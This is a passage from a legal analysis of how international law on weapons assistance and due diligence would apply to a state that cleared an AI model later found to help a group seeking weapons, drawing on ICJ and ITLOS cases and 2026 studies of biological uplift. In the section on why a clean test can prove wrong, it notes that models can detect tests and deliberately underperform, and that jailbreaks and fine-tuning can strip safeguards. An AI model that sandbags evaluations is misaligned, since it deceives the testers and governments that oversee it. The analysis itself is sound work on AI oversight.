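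A claimant relying on the Srebrenica rule must therefore show both that the state made an inadequate effort and that the event it had to prevent occurred. If A does everything it reasonably can and the group still gets help, A has committed no breach. Nor does A breach the duty to prevent if it ignores the researchers' report but no group ever appears, although its officials behaved badly.

The rule that a state breaches a duty to try only if the bad event happens may seem odd, and lawyers can reasonably dispute how far it extends. Parties to the Genocide Convention undertake simply "to prevent" the crime, while other treaties require a state to "take measures" to prevent something. A claimant could argue that a state breaches the second kind of duty on the day it should have taken the measures, whatever happens later. The Court left this argument open by saying that it was not laying down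 a general rule for every treaty with a duty of prevention. Article 14(3) does not settle the matter either, because it applies when a rule requires a state to prevent an event, and the dispute is about whether a given rule requires that or requires the measures themselves.

On the Srebrenica approach, A's duty to act began by 10 June, when it received the report. If the event to be prevented is a group receiving help, the breach could not begin before 20 June. A could therefore have left the report unread for the ten days in between without yet breaching the duty to prevent.

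### What "stringent" diligence means

The ICJ returned to both kinds of duty in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. The Court treated the climate treaties' duties to publish national inventories of emissions and to communicate a national climate plan every five years as obligations of result, so a state that never files a plan has acted wrongfully. It treated the duty to pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the plan's targets as an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes a proper effort has not acted wrongfully if it misses its target.

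The Court added that neither obligations of conduct nor obligations of result are automatically more onerous, and that some obligations have features of both. It also said that empty compliance does not satisfy an obligation of result. If a treaty requires a state to adopt policies for a purpose, the policies must be "able to achieve the required goal". By analogy, a state that had promised to test AI models for uplift would not keep its promise by merely asking each model whether it was dangerous and recording the answer.

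The United Nations text describes the standard of due diligence for the obligations of conduct as "stringent". Each state must do its utmost to make its climate plan reflect its highest possible ambition. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls this an elevated standard of diligence. She also stresses that the Court rejected some states' argument that the content of a plan is purely a matter for the state that writes it.

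Due diligence in this sense requires more than good intentions. The Court expects a state to have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant in making it work, including by monitoring private companies, according to Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025). A tribunal assesses the state's conduct objectively and does not simply defer to the state's own view of what was enough. It also considers the state's resources and the scientific knowledge available to it, but limited means do not justify undue delay. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists similar factors for international law generally, including knowledge, control over the source of the risk, and the severity of the possible harm.

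The stringent standard could extend to AI weapons assistance only by analogy. The Court adopted it mainly because climate change is a grave and urgent threat to every state and the science establishing the risk is beyond dispute. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen would be at least as grave, but the science of uplift is much less settled. Testers disagree about methods, and no body comparable to the UN's climate panel reviews their results. B could therefore argue persuasively for a high standard once somebody has demonstrated uplift in a particular model. B would find it harder to argue that A owed the same effort against a danger that no competent tester had yet found.

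### Which kind of duty do the weapons rules contain?

The existing rules mix the two kinds, sometimes within a single article.

| Rule | What it requires | Likely kind of duty | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on assistance in the three treaties; Resolution 1540's ban on support | The state itself must not help | Result | Whether unknowing help counts |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | "Necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | Result for the legal ban, conduct for prevention | Whether "necessary" means enough to succeed |
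| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Criminal law for private people; "not permit" banned activities in places under the state's control | Result for the law, unclear for "not permit" | Whether a state permits what it does not know about |
| Resolution 1540, laws and controls | "Appropriate effective" laws and "effective measures" | Result for having them, conduct for enforcing them | Whether a measure that failed can be "effective" |
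| General duty over harmful use of territory | Not knowingly to allow it | Conduct | How far it covers cyber operations |

The bans on assistance are the strictest rules in the table, because a state can always refrain from its own acts. A defence ministry that supplied nerve-agent instructions could not defend itself by arguing that it had tried hard to avoid doing so. In this case, though, any assistance came from the company.

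For private conduct, "necessary measures" is the phrase most open to a strict reading, because B could say that if the group developed a biological weapon, A's measures were plainly not the necessary ones. But a court would probably read the phrase in Article IV as a duty of due diligence. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take all "necessary" measures to prevent marine pollution, and international courts treat this as a duty of due diligence, according to Verfassungsblog. Article IV uses similar words about a similar problem, which is what private people do on a state's territory. A court would be more willing to find a guarantee in the word "prohibit", because passing a law is within a state's power.

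The duty "not to permit" in the chemical convention is harder to classify. It does not mention measures or effort, so B could argue that A broke it as soon as anyone used a server in A to assist a banned activity. A would reply that permitting something means knowing about it and letting it continue, and that it had given permission for a chatbot, not for weapons assistance. A's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but its reply is weaker after 10 June, because A then knew that the model could give such assistance and let the model stay online.

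"Effective" in Resolution 1540 probably falls between the two kinds of obligation. The climate opinion suggests that a measure must be capable of achieving its purpose, which an unenforced statute is not. It does not suggest that one failure proves a measure ineffective. A border control that stops nearly all smuggling is still effective in the normal sense.

### What exactly must not happen?

A rule of prevention must define the event to be prevented. With AI, that event could be at least three things: a released model has the dangerous capability, someone seeking a weapon receives help from the model, or someone develops a weapon. These can be months apart. The choice of event determines whether A was in breach and, if so, when.

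If the prohibited event is the capability, it was present from the day of release, 1 March, although nobody knew, and lasted until A restricted the model on 8 July, assuming that the restriction worked. The advantage of such a rule is that a state can be in breach before anyone is hurt, and the claimant does not have to find a terrorist. But the drafters would have to say how to measure the capability. If they count what the model can do with its safeguards off, many useful scientific models might be unlawful however well their developers guard them. If they count what a user can get with the safeguards on, each new jailbreak starts the prohibited event and each repair ends it, so a state could go in and out of breach several times in a month without making any decision.

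Receipt of help fits the word "assist" in the existing treaties better. In A's case it began on 20 June and ended on 5 July. The rule would have to specify who the recipient is, because the outside researchers also obtained dangerous answers when they demonstrated the uplift on 1 June, and it would be perverse to treat their test as the harm. Limiting the event to people who seek a weapon would exclude the researchers, but often only the company's records will show what a user wanted. The event would also end when the help stopped, even though the group kept what it had learned, so A's restriction on 8 July came too late to end it.

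The third possible event, a weapon, is harder to identify than it sounds, because the biological convention covers development and acquisition as well as manufacture, and the chemical convention also bans development. A court could find that a group developed a weapon even if its laboratory work failed. The Srebrenica judgment also supports an early date, since the ICJ placed the breach at the moment when the commission of genocide begins. In A's case, the group's use of the model shows that it wanted a weapon, but nothing establishes that it started laboratory work, and this event never happened if the group only asked questions.

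Under current law, the event a state must prevent is either help or the development of a weapon, depending on the rule. No treaty makes it unlawful for a model merely to have a dangerous capability. The Beijing red lines focus on capability, and the Global Call's example focuses on deployment, which is close to the same thing. If either proposal became law, a state would be in breach much earlier than under the current weapons treaties.

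### Three ways to draft an AI rule

Drafters of a new weapons-assistance prohibition could have each state guarantee that no model released from its territory gives uplift. The treaty would have to state that a party is responsible however careful it was, because a duty to "ensure" safe models might be read as requiring only best efforts. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a treaty under which states must "ensure" that private mining companies comply with the rules. It held that states had to make the best possible efforts, not guarantee that every company would comply.

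Alternatively, the treaty could require "all appropriate measures" to prevent uplift. This familiar formula would take most of its content from the decisions on climate and the sea: a licensing or testing system, monitoring of companies, and enforcement. What it requires would change as testing improves, so a method that was good enough in 2026 might be careless in 2028. The drawback is that A could not know in advance exactly what a tribunal would expect, and B would have to learn what A had done before it knew whether it had a case.

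Fixed procedural duties would be more precise than a general duty to try properly. A treaty might require every party to test the most capable models before release, with safeguards on and off, and to restrict a model within 14 days of receiving a credible report that it helps people make weapons. These would be obligations of result, but the required result would be completing those steps on time, not preventing all weapons assistance. A state that missed a step would be in breach even if it had made a sincere effort.

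A state can breach such duties without causing harm, as a 2010 ICJ judgment shows. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina before giving the notice that their treaty required. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, although it did not find a breach of the duty to prevent pollution. Similarly, B could show that A had missed a deadline without showing that anyone had been harmed.

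The table applies each model to Country A, with each possible event.

| Drafting model | Event: capability | Event: help to a weapons seeker | Event: weapon development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Breach from 1 March to 8 July | Breach from 20 June to 5 July | Breach only if development began |
| All appropriate measures | Breach if A's effort fell short, even if no group appeared | Breach from 20 June at the earliest, if A's effort fell short | Breach only if A's effort fell short and development began |
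| Restriction within 14 days of a report | Breach from 25 June to 8 July | Same dates | Same dates |

If A must guarantee that the model is incapable of helping to make weapons, A is in breach for more than four months, including the period when no one knew of the problem. A may not be in breach at all if it must instead guarantee that no weapon is developed. A strict duty can therefore be less demanding in practice than a duty of effort if it depends on an event that comes late or is hard to prove.

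Whether A met the deadline depends on when the 14 days begin, not on an event, so the answer is the same in every column. If A had 14 days from receiving the report, it had to act by 24 June and was late. If it had 14 days from confirming the report, its deadline was 8 July, the day it restricted the model, so it complied. Counting from confirmation would also reward states for confirming reports slowly. A sensible text would count from receipt or set a separate deadline for checking the report.

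Even if A had met the deadline by restricting the model on 24 June, the group would still have had four days of help. Negotiators could shorten the period to 48 hours, but governments would then have to restrict models based on reports they had not had time to check, and some of those reports would be wrong.

### Should the duty be strict?

The best argument for a guarantee is that a breach would be easier to prove. To prove a lack of effort, B would need to know which tests A's institute ran, what the results were and who overruled whom. A would say that this is secret, often with good reason, because a detailed account of a bioweapons test can itself be dangerous. The French doctor's patient can at least see the medical records, but a foreign government asking for another country's weapons files would normally get nothing. Under a guarantee against capability, B could rely on a demonstration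 of what the model does.

A strict rule is also attractive because it offers more certainty. Under a duty of effort, any government could argue afterwards that its conduct was reasonable, and a tribunal might take years to decide. The parties would have fewer facts to argue about under a strict rule.

Incentives also favour a duty to succeed, up to a point. A state that is responsible only for carelessness has reason to test well, but less reason to ask whether it should allow a very dangerous kind of model at all. If careful testing still leaves a one-in-fifty chance of disaster and the disaster happens, the state owes nothing and other countries bear the loss. A duty to succeed makes the state that benefits from the industry consider that remaining risk too.

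One argument against requiring states to succeed is that neither developers nor governments can guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold. Failing to find a jailbreak in testing does not prove that none exists. A government that understood this would know when signing that it was likely to break the treaty eventually, and the countries with the largest AI companies would have the most reason not to join. Without them, the treaty would mainly bind states that have no such models to clear.

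A strict duty could also discourage honesty. Under a guarantee against capability, A in effect admitted on 24 June, when it confirmed the finding, that it had been in breach since March. An institute in that position might investigate less thoroughly or delay recording what it found. A duty of effort has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it covers what a state should have known and so makes wilful ignorance less useful. This objection seems at least as serious as the one about participation, because outsiders often discover this kind of danger first and other states depend on prompt and candid warnings.

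The Chemical Weapons Convention is one example of a strict duty in weapons law. It gave parties with declared stockpiles ten years to destroy them, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, joined despite the strict deadline, and both missed the final date. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other parties did not punish them and responded mainly by requiring more reporting. Still, the fixed date made the delay obvious and let others measure the two states' progress for more than a decade. The comparison with AI is limited, because a state with enough money and time can destroy a known stockpile but cannot prove that a model has no dangerous capability.

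Drafters could also require a state to pay for harm even when it has done nothing wrong. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object causes on the ground, even if the launch was lawful and careful. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid three million in settlement. No general rule of this kind covers AI. In its climate opinion, the Court left open the possibility that strict liability for hazardous but lawful acts is developing, without saying that it already exists. A compensation rule would cover B for harm that occurs despite careful testing, and A could accept it without conceding that it had broken its promise.

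For the prohibition itself, fixed steps backed by a duty of effort look more workable than a guarantee. Governments control whether they test, whether they pass on a warning and how quickly they restrict a hosted model, so it is fair to hold them strictly responsible for those steps. They do not control whether an unknown jailbreak exists. Without the duty of effort, a state could run the required test badly, or wait until the last permitted day to act even though it knew that someone was using the model to make a weapon.

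## Was the original clearance itself a breach?

No treaty yet specifies the steps a government must take before it clears an AI model, so a court would have to judge Country A's decision of 1 March under the existing duties of effort. A mistake alone is not a breach, so Country B would have to establish what A's institute knew and did before 1 March and compare that with what a competent institute would have done at the time.

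### Judging by the knowledge of the day

The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) called due diligence "a variable concept" in its 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. Measures that were once diligent enough may no longer be enough when new scientific or technological knowledge appears. The standard also rises with the risk, so a state must generally take more care over mining a deposit than over looking for one.

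This protects A from hindsight. Nobody demonstrated the new method until 1 June, so B cannot call A careless for not using it three months earlier. But A cannot rely on outdated practice either. If other governments' institutes were testing models together with search and coding tools by the previous autumn, while A's institute still only typed in questions, A's method would have been out of date on 1 March, even if its own written guidelines allowed it.

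The chamber applied the same idea to the mining rules themselves. Older regulations for one kind of mineral referred only to the best available technology, while newer ones for another kind required "best environmental practices". The chamber thought that the older regulations should be read in light of the newer ones, because states had become convinced that the higher standard was needed. By analogy, a tribunal could use the testing practice of 2026 to decide which measures are "necessary" under the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the convention predates language models by decades.

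What A knew on 1 March includes what it should have known. That would cover published research, warnings from other governments and the developer's test results, which A could have requested. A would not be expected to know about a method that researchers had kept to themselves. A paper posted online on 26 February is a harder case. A court would probably ask whether a competent institute would have noticed it within three days, and whether A could have postponed its decision while it checked.

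### Assessment before approval, monitoring after it

The case about Uruguay's pulp mills helps show whether A had to test at all. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that a state planning works that could affect the river or its water quality fails to exercise due diligence if it does not assess their potential effects. It added that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment wherever a proposed industrial activity risks significant cross-border harm, in particular to a shared resource. The state must make the assessment before the project goes ahead and, where necessary, monitor the effects throughout the project's life.

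Ten months later, ITLOS described environmental assessment as an obligation under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law. It also thought the Court's reasoning broad enough to cover the seabed beyond any country's borders. Extending that reasoning to AI is a longer step, because a mill pollutes in normal operation, whereas a model helps to make a weapon only if someone asks it to. But the core of the reasoning, that a state cannot take proper care over a danger it has not examined, seems just as true of a highly capable model. A claimant could reasonably argue from this for a duty to test, but only by analogy.

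If the analogy holds, A's duty did not end on 1 March. An institute that tested the model very well but then stopped watching for signs that the finding was wrong would fall short of that duty.

The Pulp Mills case between Argentina and Uruguay gives some indication of how closely a court would examine the test itself. The International Court of Justice left the content of an environmental impact assessment largely to each state, but required the state to consider the project's size, nature and likely impact and to exercise due diligence. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites for one of the mills. The Court was not persuaded, partly because an outside study showed that the company had evaluated four locations before choosing one.

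The two countries also disagreed about how the river flowed. Argentina had built a three-dimensional model and measured the current at ten depths for about a year, while the mill's owner had used a two-dimensional model for its assessment. The Court saw no need to examine either model's scientific validity in detail. It relied on water-quality limits that both countries had already agreed, and found that Argentina had not shown that the mill's discharges broke them in a way that put Uruguay in breach.

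B therefore could not win just by showing that a more elaborate test existed. But the judges in the river case had an agreed standard to rely on, and states have none for uplift. A court would have to evaluate A's methods itself, probably with experts' help, or leave A wide discretion.

### Six factors that set the level of effort

Besson divides the standard of due diligence into two parts. The first is a minimum that any reasonable state must meet, and the second adjusts the required effort to the particular state and danger. She lists six factors for this adjustment, and the table applies them to a body that tests AI models.

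| Factor | What it means for a testing body | Country A on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | What its staff knew, and what competent staff would have known | Nobody had demonstrated serious uplift in this model, but research on similar models was available |
| Capacity to act | Its experts, laboratories, computing power, money and time | A has a specialist institute, so a court would expect more of A than of a state without one |
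| Control over the source | Its access to the model, and the government's power to delay release or set conditions | Potentially strong, because a company in A runs the model |
| Degree of risk | How likely it is that the model could help someone make a weapon | Depends on the test results and on results for earlier models |
| Severity of the harm | The worst plausible use | Very high for a contagious pathogen, lower for many cyberattacks |
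| Vulnerability or special quality of those protected | Who would suffer, and whether they could protect themselves | Includes people abroad who had no say in the clearance |

Vulnerability is the factor least certain to apply here. Besson's examples include children and residents of polluted areas, and most of the law on this factor concerns human rights. One could extend it to countries with weak health systems, which would suffer most in an epidemic, but a tribunal might treat that vulnerability as part of the severity of the harm.

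A state's capacity can raise or lower the standard it must meet. In its discussion of precaution, ITLOS said that the standard depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to a given state. A poor country with no AI institute would not have to match Britain's. The chamber also worried that companies would move to countries with lighter controls, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience". An AI developer could do the same. It seems right, then, that a state unable to test a highly capable model should ask another government for its results or withhold clearance, rather than clear the model on trust.

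An engineered epidemic would be catastrophic but may be very unlikely. Besson warns against assessing such risks by costs and benefits alone, because due diligence requires public institutions to give reasons for what they do. She also accepts that the duty must not impose a disproportionate burden. State A would not have to run a laboratory trial for every minor update to the model, but it would need a good reason for omitting one when a new model was much better at biology than any earlier model.

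She criticises the trend towards reducing diligence to a list of procedures. Judges can more easily check whether a state completed a list than decide whether it acted reasonably, but a state can complete the list and still be careless. For example, A's institute might run every test in its manual, get an unusually low score from a model known to be strong in biology, and fail to investigate why.

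### What studies of biological uplift had measured

Two large studies appeared in February 2026, in time for a state making its clearance decision on 1 March. They gave very different impressions of how much AI helps beginners in biology, mainly because one measured laboratory work and the other measured answers on a computer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) were switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the creation of a virus from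 its genetic sequence. The virus is not dangerous, and laboratories commonly use it to carry genes.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

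These results do not prove that AI gives no uplift, though a government could easily misread them that way. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because people may get better at using AI and the tools built around models may improve.

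The computer-based study found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as well as they could have.

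This study has its own weaknesses. Ten people did the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 people with programming experience did the longer coding tasks. A few participants found some of the test questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate what an expert could do with more time. These flaws make the exact multiple less reliable but seem unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

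The two studies' results differ partly because people can know what to do without being able to do it. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows people how to handle cells and equipment better than text does. The models also frequently gave wrong sequences and materials on a DNA assembly task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer.

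If beginners are held back mainly by a lack of manual skill, a newer model with better knowledge of biology may not help them much more. If the main obstacle is wrong answers from the model, a more accurate model could remove it within months. A state that relied on the laboratory trial to clear a newer model would have to explain why it expected a lack of manual skill to keep holding beginners back. Both studies used models from 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

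Neither study measured how much AI helps experts. Experts may need less advice, but they can spot a model's errors and already have the practical skill that the novices lacked. A clearance based only on tests of novices could therefore miss the risk from the people most able to turn a model's help into a weapon. Both studies used internet access as their baseline, but a government measuring a model's uplift may also want to compare the model with other available models.

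Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2025 Anthropic ran longer trials in which novices used its models to work on acquiring biological weapons. The trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety classification. A government that cleared a comparable model without asking for the developer's trials would have struggled to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

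### Why a clean test can prove wrong

Although A's institute could not have known on 1 March what the researchers would demonstrate on 1 June, it could have known that outsiders often get more from a model than its first testers did, and planned for that. A clearance is not careless merely because this kind of failure was foreseeable, but foreseeability affects which tests and follow-up a court would expect.

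The best-known reason a cleared model is later found to help make weapons is a new jailbreak, which exposes an ability the model already had. By 2026, it was well known that safeguards could fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. A careful institute would therefore also test the model with its safeguards off, to learn what a successful jailbreak would expose. If the model were dangerous without them, the clearance would depend on how well they worked, and the institute should say so.

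Sometimes the safeguards hold but the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Later users ask better questions, divide a problem into smaller parts, or connect the model to search engines, scientific databases and laboratory software. Models working alone had produced strong results, a warning that a trial with novices can understate a model's abilities. Scoring can also hide those abilities. In one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer, which fairly measures the help an ordinary user would get but not what the model knows. If suitable tools were available on 1 March, A should have tested with them or explained why it did not. A could not have tested with a tool that first appeared in May, although it could have expected tools in general to improve.

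Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. It can weaken safeguards or improve the model's performance in a specialist field, so the model people use is no longer quite the one the institute tested. A provider can decide who fine-tunes a hosted model and can inspect the results, but it has no such control over copies of an open-weight model. By 2023, researchers had shown that they could remove an open-weight model's safeguards cheaply. A state that knew the company planned to publish the weights should have treated it as close to certain that someone would do this, and tested a fine-tuned copy before clearing the release.

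Developers also change models after testing. An update may make the model better at biology, give it a new tool or loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless questions. These changes happen fast, and two new models became available to participants during the eight-week laboratory trial. The company knows about an update before anyone else, so A could have limited its clearance to the tested version and required the company to report significant changes. Without such a condition, A would have a weak excuse for not knowing that the model had changed.

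Another cause is a gap in the testing. If an institute uses only written questions, it does not learn what happens in a laboratory, and if it tests only novices, it does not learn how the model helps an expert. In these cases the institute knows what it has not tested when it clears the model. It may still have a good reason for the gap, because a trial like that of Hong and colleagues needs a secure laboratory, more than a hundred people and two months of sessions, and a developer may release a better model before the trial ends. A government with limited resources could reasonably use smaller trials and written tests, but it could not reasonably report that it had found no uplift in the laboratory if it had not tested there.

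The most awkward problem for testers is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It might give weaker or more cautious answers than in ordinary use, so even accurately recorded results could be misleading. Researchers had shown by 2024 that language models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. A could therefore have foreseen the problem, but had no reliable way to rule it out. It could make the tests resemble ordinary use, look for unexplained drops in performance on sensitive subjects, and check its findings against what the model did after release. If A took these steps and its test results were still misleading because the model behaved differently under test, a court should be slow to find A careless.

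### Does uncertainty itself create a duty to act?

A government might argue that it owed no special effort in March because scientists had not established that AI gives serious uplift. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reject this kind of argument about a different danger, human extinction caused by AI. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely this is, but argue that because the probability is not zero and the harm would be immense, uncertainty cannot justify inaction.

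One argument derives an obligation on states to regulate the development of AI from two rules. The first is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone measures against potentially irreversible harm. The argument treats this as a general principle of international law, so it would apply to AI without a new treaty. The second is the right to life in human rights law, which can require a state to take active steps to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

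The argument applies fairly well to weapons assistance. The evidence about uplift is more direct than the evidence about extinction, because researchers can measure how much a model helps someone with a task. The possible harm is smaller, but an epidemic or a chemical attack would still be serious. The human rights step has the same problem as Boutin's argument, because the victims may live outside A's jurisdiction.

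The main objection is that precaution may not be a binding legal duty. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact contours remain debated, and Besson notes that international law has not yet established whether it is binding in general. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting the river treaty, and it rejected Argentina's claim that precaution shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. In 2011 ITLOS saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet clearly part of it. The mining regulations in that case expressly required a precautionary approach, but the weapons treaties do not.

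B has a more modest argument that is much easier to make. The chamber also said that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's duty of due diligence. A state breaches that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" where the scientific evidence is insufficient. B could apply this reasoning to the weapons treaties without proving that precaution binds every state as a separate rule. It would have to show that A owed a duty of effort and ignored a plausible warning.

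On this view, A could not justify releasing a highly capable model untested by saying that nobody had proved it dangerous. But precaution would not make a careful clearance unlawful, because testing is itself a precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, which the mining regulations follow, refers to "cost-effective measures" and does not require states to forbid everything that might be harmful. B would struggle to argue that A had to keep a useful model off the market because of a risk that good tests had not found.

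### A careful and a careless clearance

Suppose there are two scenarios in which Country A clears the same model on 1 March and the researchers prove the clearance wrong on 1 June. In the careful scenario, the institute tests the model for six weeks, with its safeguards on and off and with the tools that users are likely to have. Novices and experts take part. The institute finds that the model gives some help with routine biology but none that the institute considers serious. It notes that it had no time for a full laboratory trial, and clears this version of the model for six months.

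In the careless version, the company is about to launch and the minister wants a quick answer. The institute spends two days asking the model written questions with its safeguards on. The model refuses most of them, and the institute records that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. One biologist on the staff objects that a refusal does not show a lack of knowledge. Nobody replies, and the company changes the model again before release.

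Both institutes issue a one-page statement that they found no unacceptable uplift, so the statement alone would not help B. The difference between the institutes would appear in the records behind their statements.

| Record | Careful clearance | Careless clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Exact version, tools and safeguard settings | Product name only |
| Test plan | Methods and limit for unacceptable uplift, dated before testing | No limit, or one chosen after the results came in |
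| Results | Scores with safeguards on and off, with refusals counted separately | Refusals counted as lack of ability |
| People involved | Qualifications of testers and participants, and hours spent | Names on a sign-off sheet |
| Outside evidence | Studies, developer's trials and foreign warnings considered | None requested |
| Doubts | Objections, replies and known gaps | An unanswered memo |
| Conditions of release | Notice of changes, a named monitor and a date for retesting | None |

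The dates on these records matter as much as their contents. A test plan written in July, after the company had restricted the model, would show little about the care A took in February. The unanswered memo would be especially damaging because it would prove that someone in A's institute had seen the weakness before the clearance. Secret records could still be useful if A kept them properly and could later show them to a tribunal in confidence.

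On these facts, the careful A probably did not breach a duty of effort by clearing the model, because it used methods that were reasonable at the time and did not hide what it had not tested. B could criticise the lack of a laboratory trial, but it would have to show that a competent government in A's position would have insisted on one.

The careless A is in a much worse position once the group obtains help on 20 June. A could argue that even a good test in February would have missed a method that nobody had yet demonstrated. Under the Srebrenica approach, this would not be a full defence, because a state that failed to use the means it had cannot escape responsibility by proving that they would not have worked. The argument would matter more in deciding how much compensation A owed. B would still have to show that the failure was serious enough to count as manifest. Two days of questions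 followed by an ignored objection would be good evidence that it was.

The records might also show that A tested thoroughly but gave nobody the job of reading outside reports after release. In that case, the clearance of 1 March might be sound and the failure to monitor a separate fault. If the researchers' report then went unread from 10 June, A could not excuse the delay by pointing to the quality of its original tests.

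## What must a state do once it learns of the danger?

Even if Country A cleared the model without fault, its legal position changed on 10 June, when it received the researchers' report. From then on, a court would judge each day's decision to leave the model online by what A knew that day.

A prompt response can limit the consequences of even a careless clearance. If Country A had effectively restricted the model on 11 June, the group that started on 20 June would have got no help from it. Country B then could not have shown a breach of the duty to prevent, because that duty is breached only if the event to be prevented happens.

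The closest guidance on how a state should respond when it learns of a danger comes from two cases, one about a state that gave no warning of a minefield and one about a state that let militants seize an embassy.

### The minefield off Albania

In October 1946 the British destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and a second destroyer hit another mine while towing the *Saumarez*. Britain alleged that Albania had arranged for Yugoslav ships to lay the mines. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (1949) found the evidence for this too weak and never established who had laid them, so Albania's responsibility depended on whether it had known about the minefield.

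The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters they were in. But that control made it hard for Britain to collect direct proof, so the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The Court concluded from several facts that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent at least two hours in the area. When the experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers on shore clearly saw and heard it. After the explosions, Albania complained to the United Nations about British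 minesweeping but did not protest about the mines or open an inquiry.

Albania's responsibility also depended on whether it had enough time to act. The Court accepted that Albania might have been unable to issue a general notice to shipping if the mines had been laid the night before. But a lookout reported the British ships at about 1 p.m., almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania could have warned them directly, but the Court found that "nothing was attempted".

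B could use the same kind of indirect evidence against A. If A's institute called an urgent meeting on the morning of 11 June, A could hardly claim that nobody had read the report. If A opened no inquiry, that might suggest that officials preferred not to know. The judgment has a weakness as a precedent, however. Albania's own lawyer conceded that Albania would have been responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships, so the Court did not have to answer arguments against a duty to warn.

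### The embassy in Tehran

The International Court of Justice (1980) found that Iran had broken its obligations during the seizure of the American embassy while the militants were still acting privately, before Iran adopted the seizure as its own act. The attack lasted about three hours, and no police officer, soldier or official tried to stop it. The Court held that this inaction was by itself a "clear and serious violation" of Iran's duty to protect the embassy. Iran knew its obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that it had to act urgently, and had the means to do so.

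The Court judged Iran's means partly by what Iran had done on other occasions. In February 1979, Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the same embassy from armed attackers. In November, the authorities did not interfere when militants attacked two American consulates, but a day later they promptly got intruders to leave an Iraqi consulate. A court could examine A's record in the same way. If A had persuaded another company the previous year to block a dangerous function within two days, A would find it hard to explain why this restriction took 28 days.

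Once the militants held the embassy, Iran's duty was "at once to make every effort" to end the occupation. B would rely on those words, but A's situation differed in two ways. Treaties give embassies special protection, and Iran could see the attack happening, whereas on 10 June A had a report of what the model could do and no sign that anyone was using it for a weapon. The cases would be more alike if the company had called A to say that a user was asking for help with a nerve agent at that moment.

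### When delay becomes a continuing breach

Under Article 14(2) of the ILC Articles, a breach by a continuing act lasts as long as the act continues and conflicts with the obligation. The International Law Commission's example is a state that keeps in force a law that conflicts with a treaty. A completed act does not become a continuing breach just because its effects last.

A's clearance could be either a completed act or a continuing one. If it was a single finding, A completed the act on 1 March. If it was a standing permission that A could withdraw at any time, maintaining it after 24 June looks more like keeping an unlawful statute in force. Even then, B would have to identify an obligation that the permission breached.

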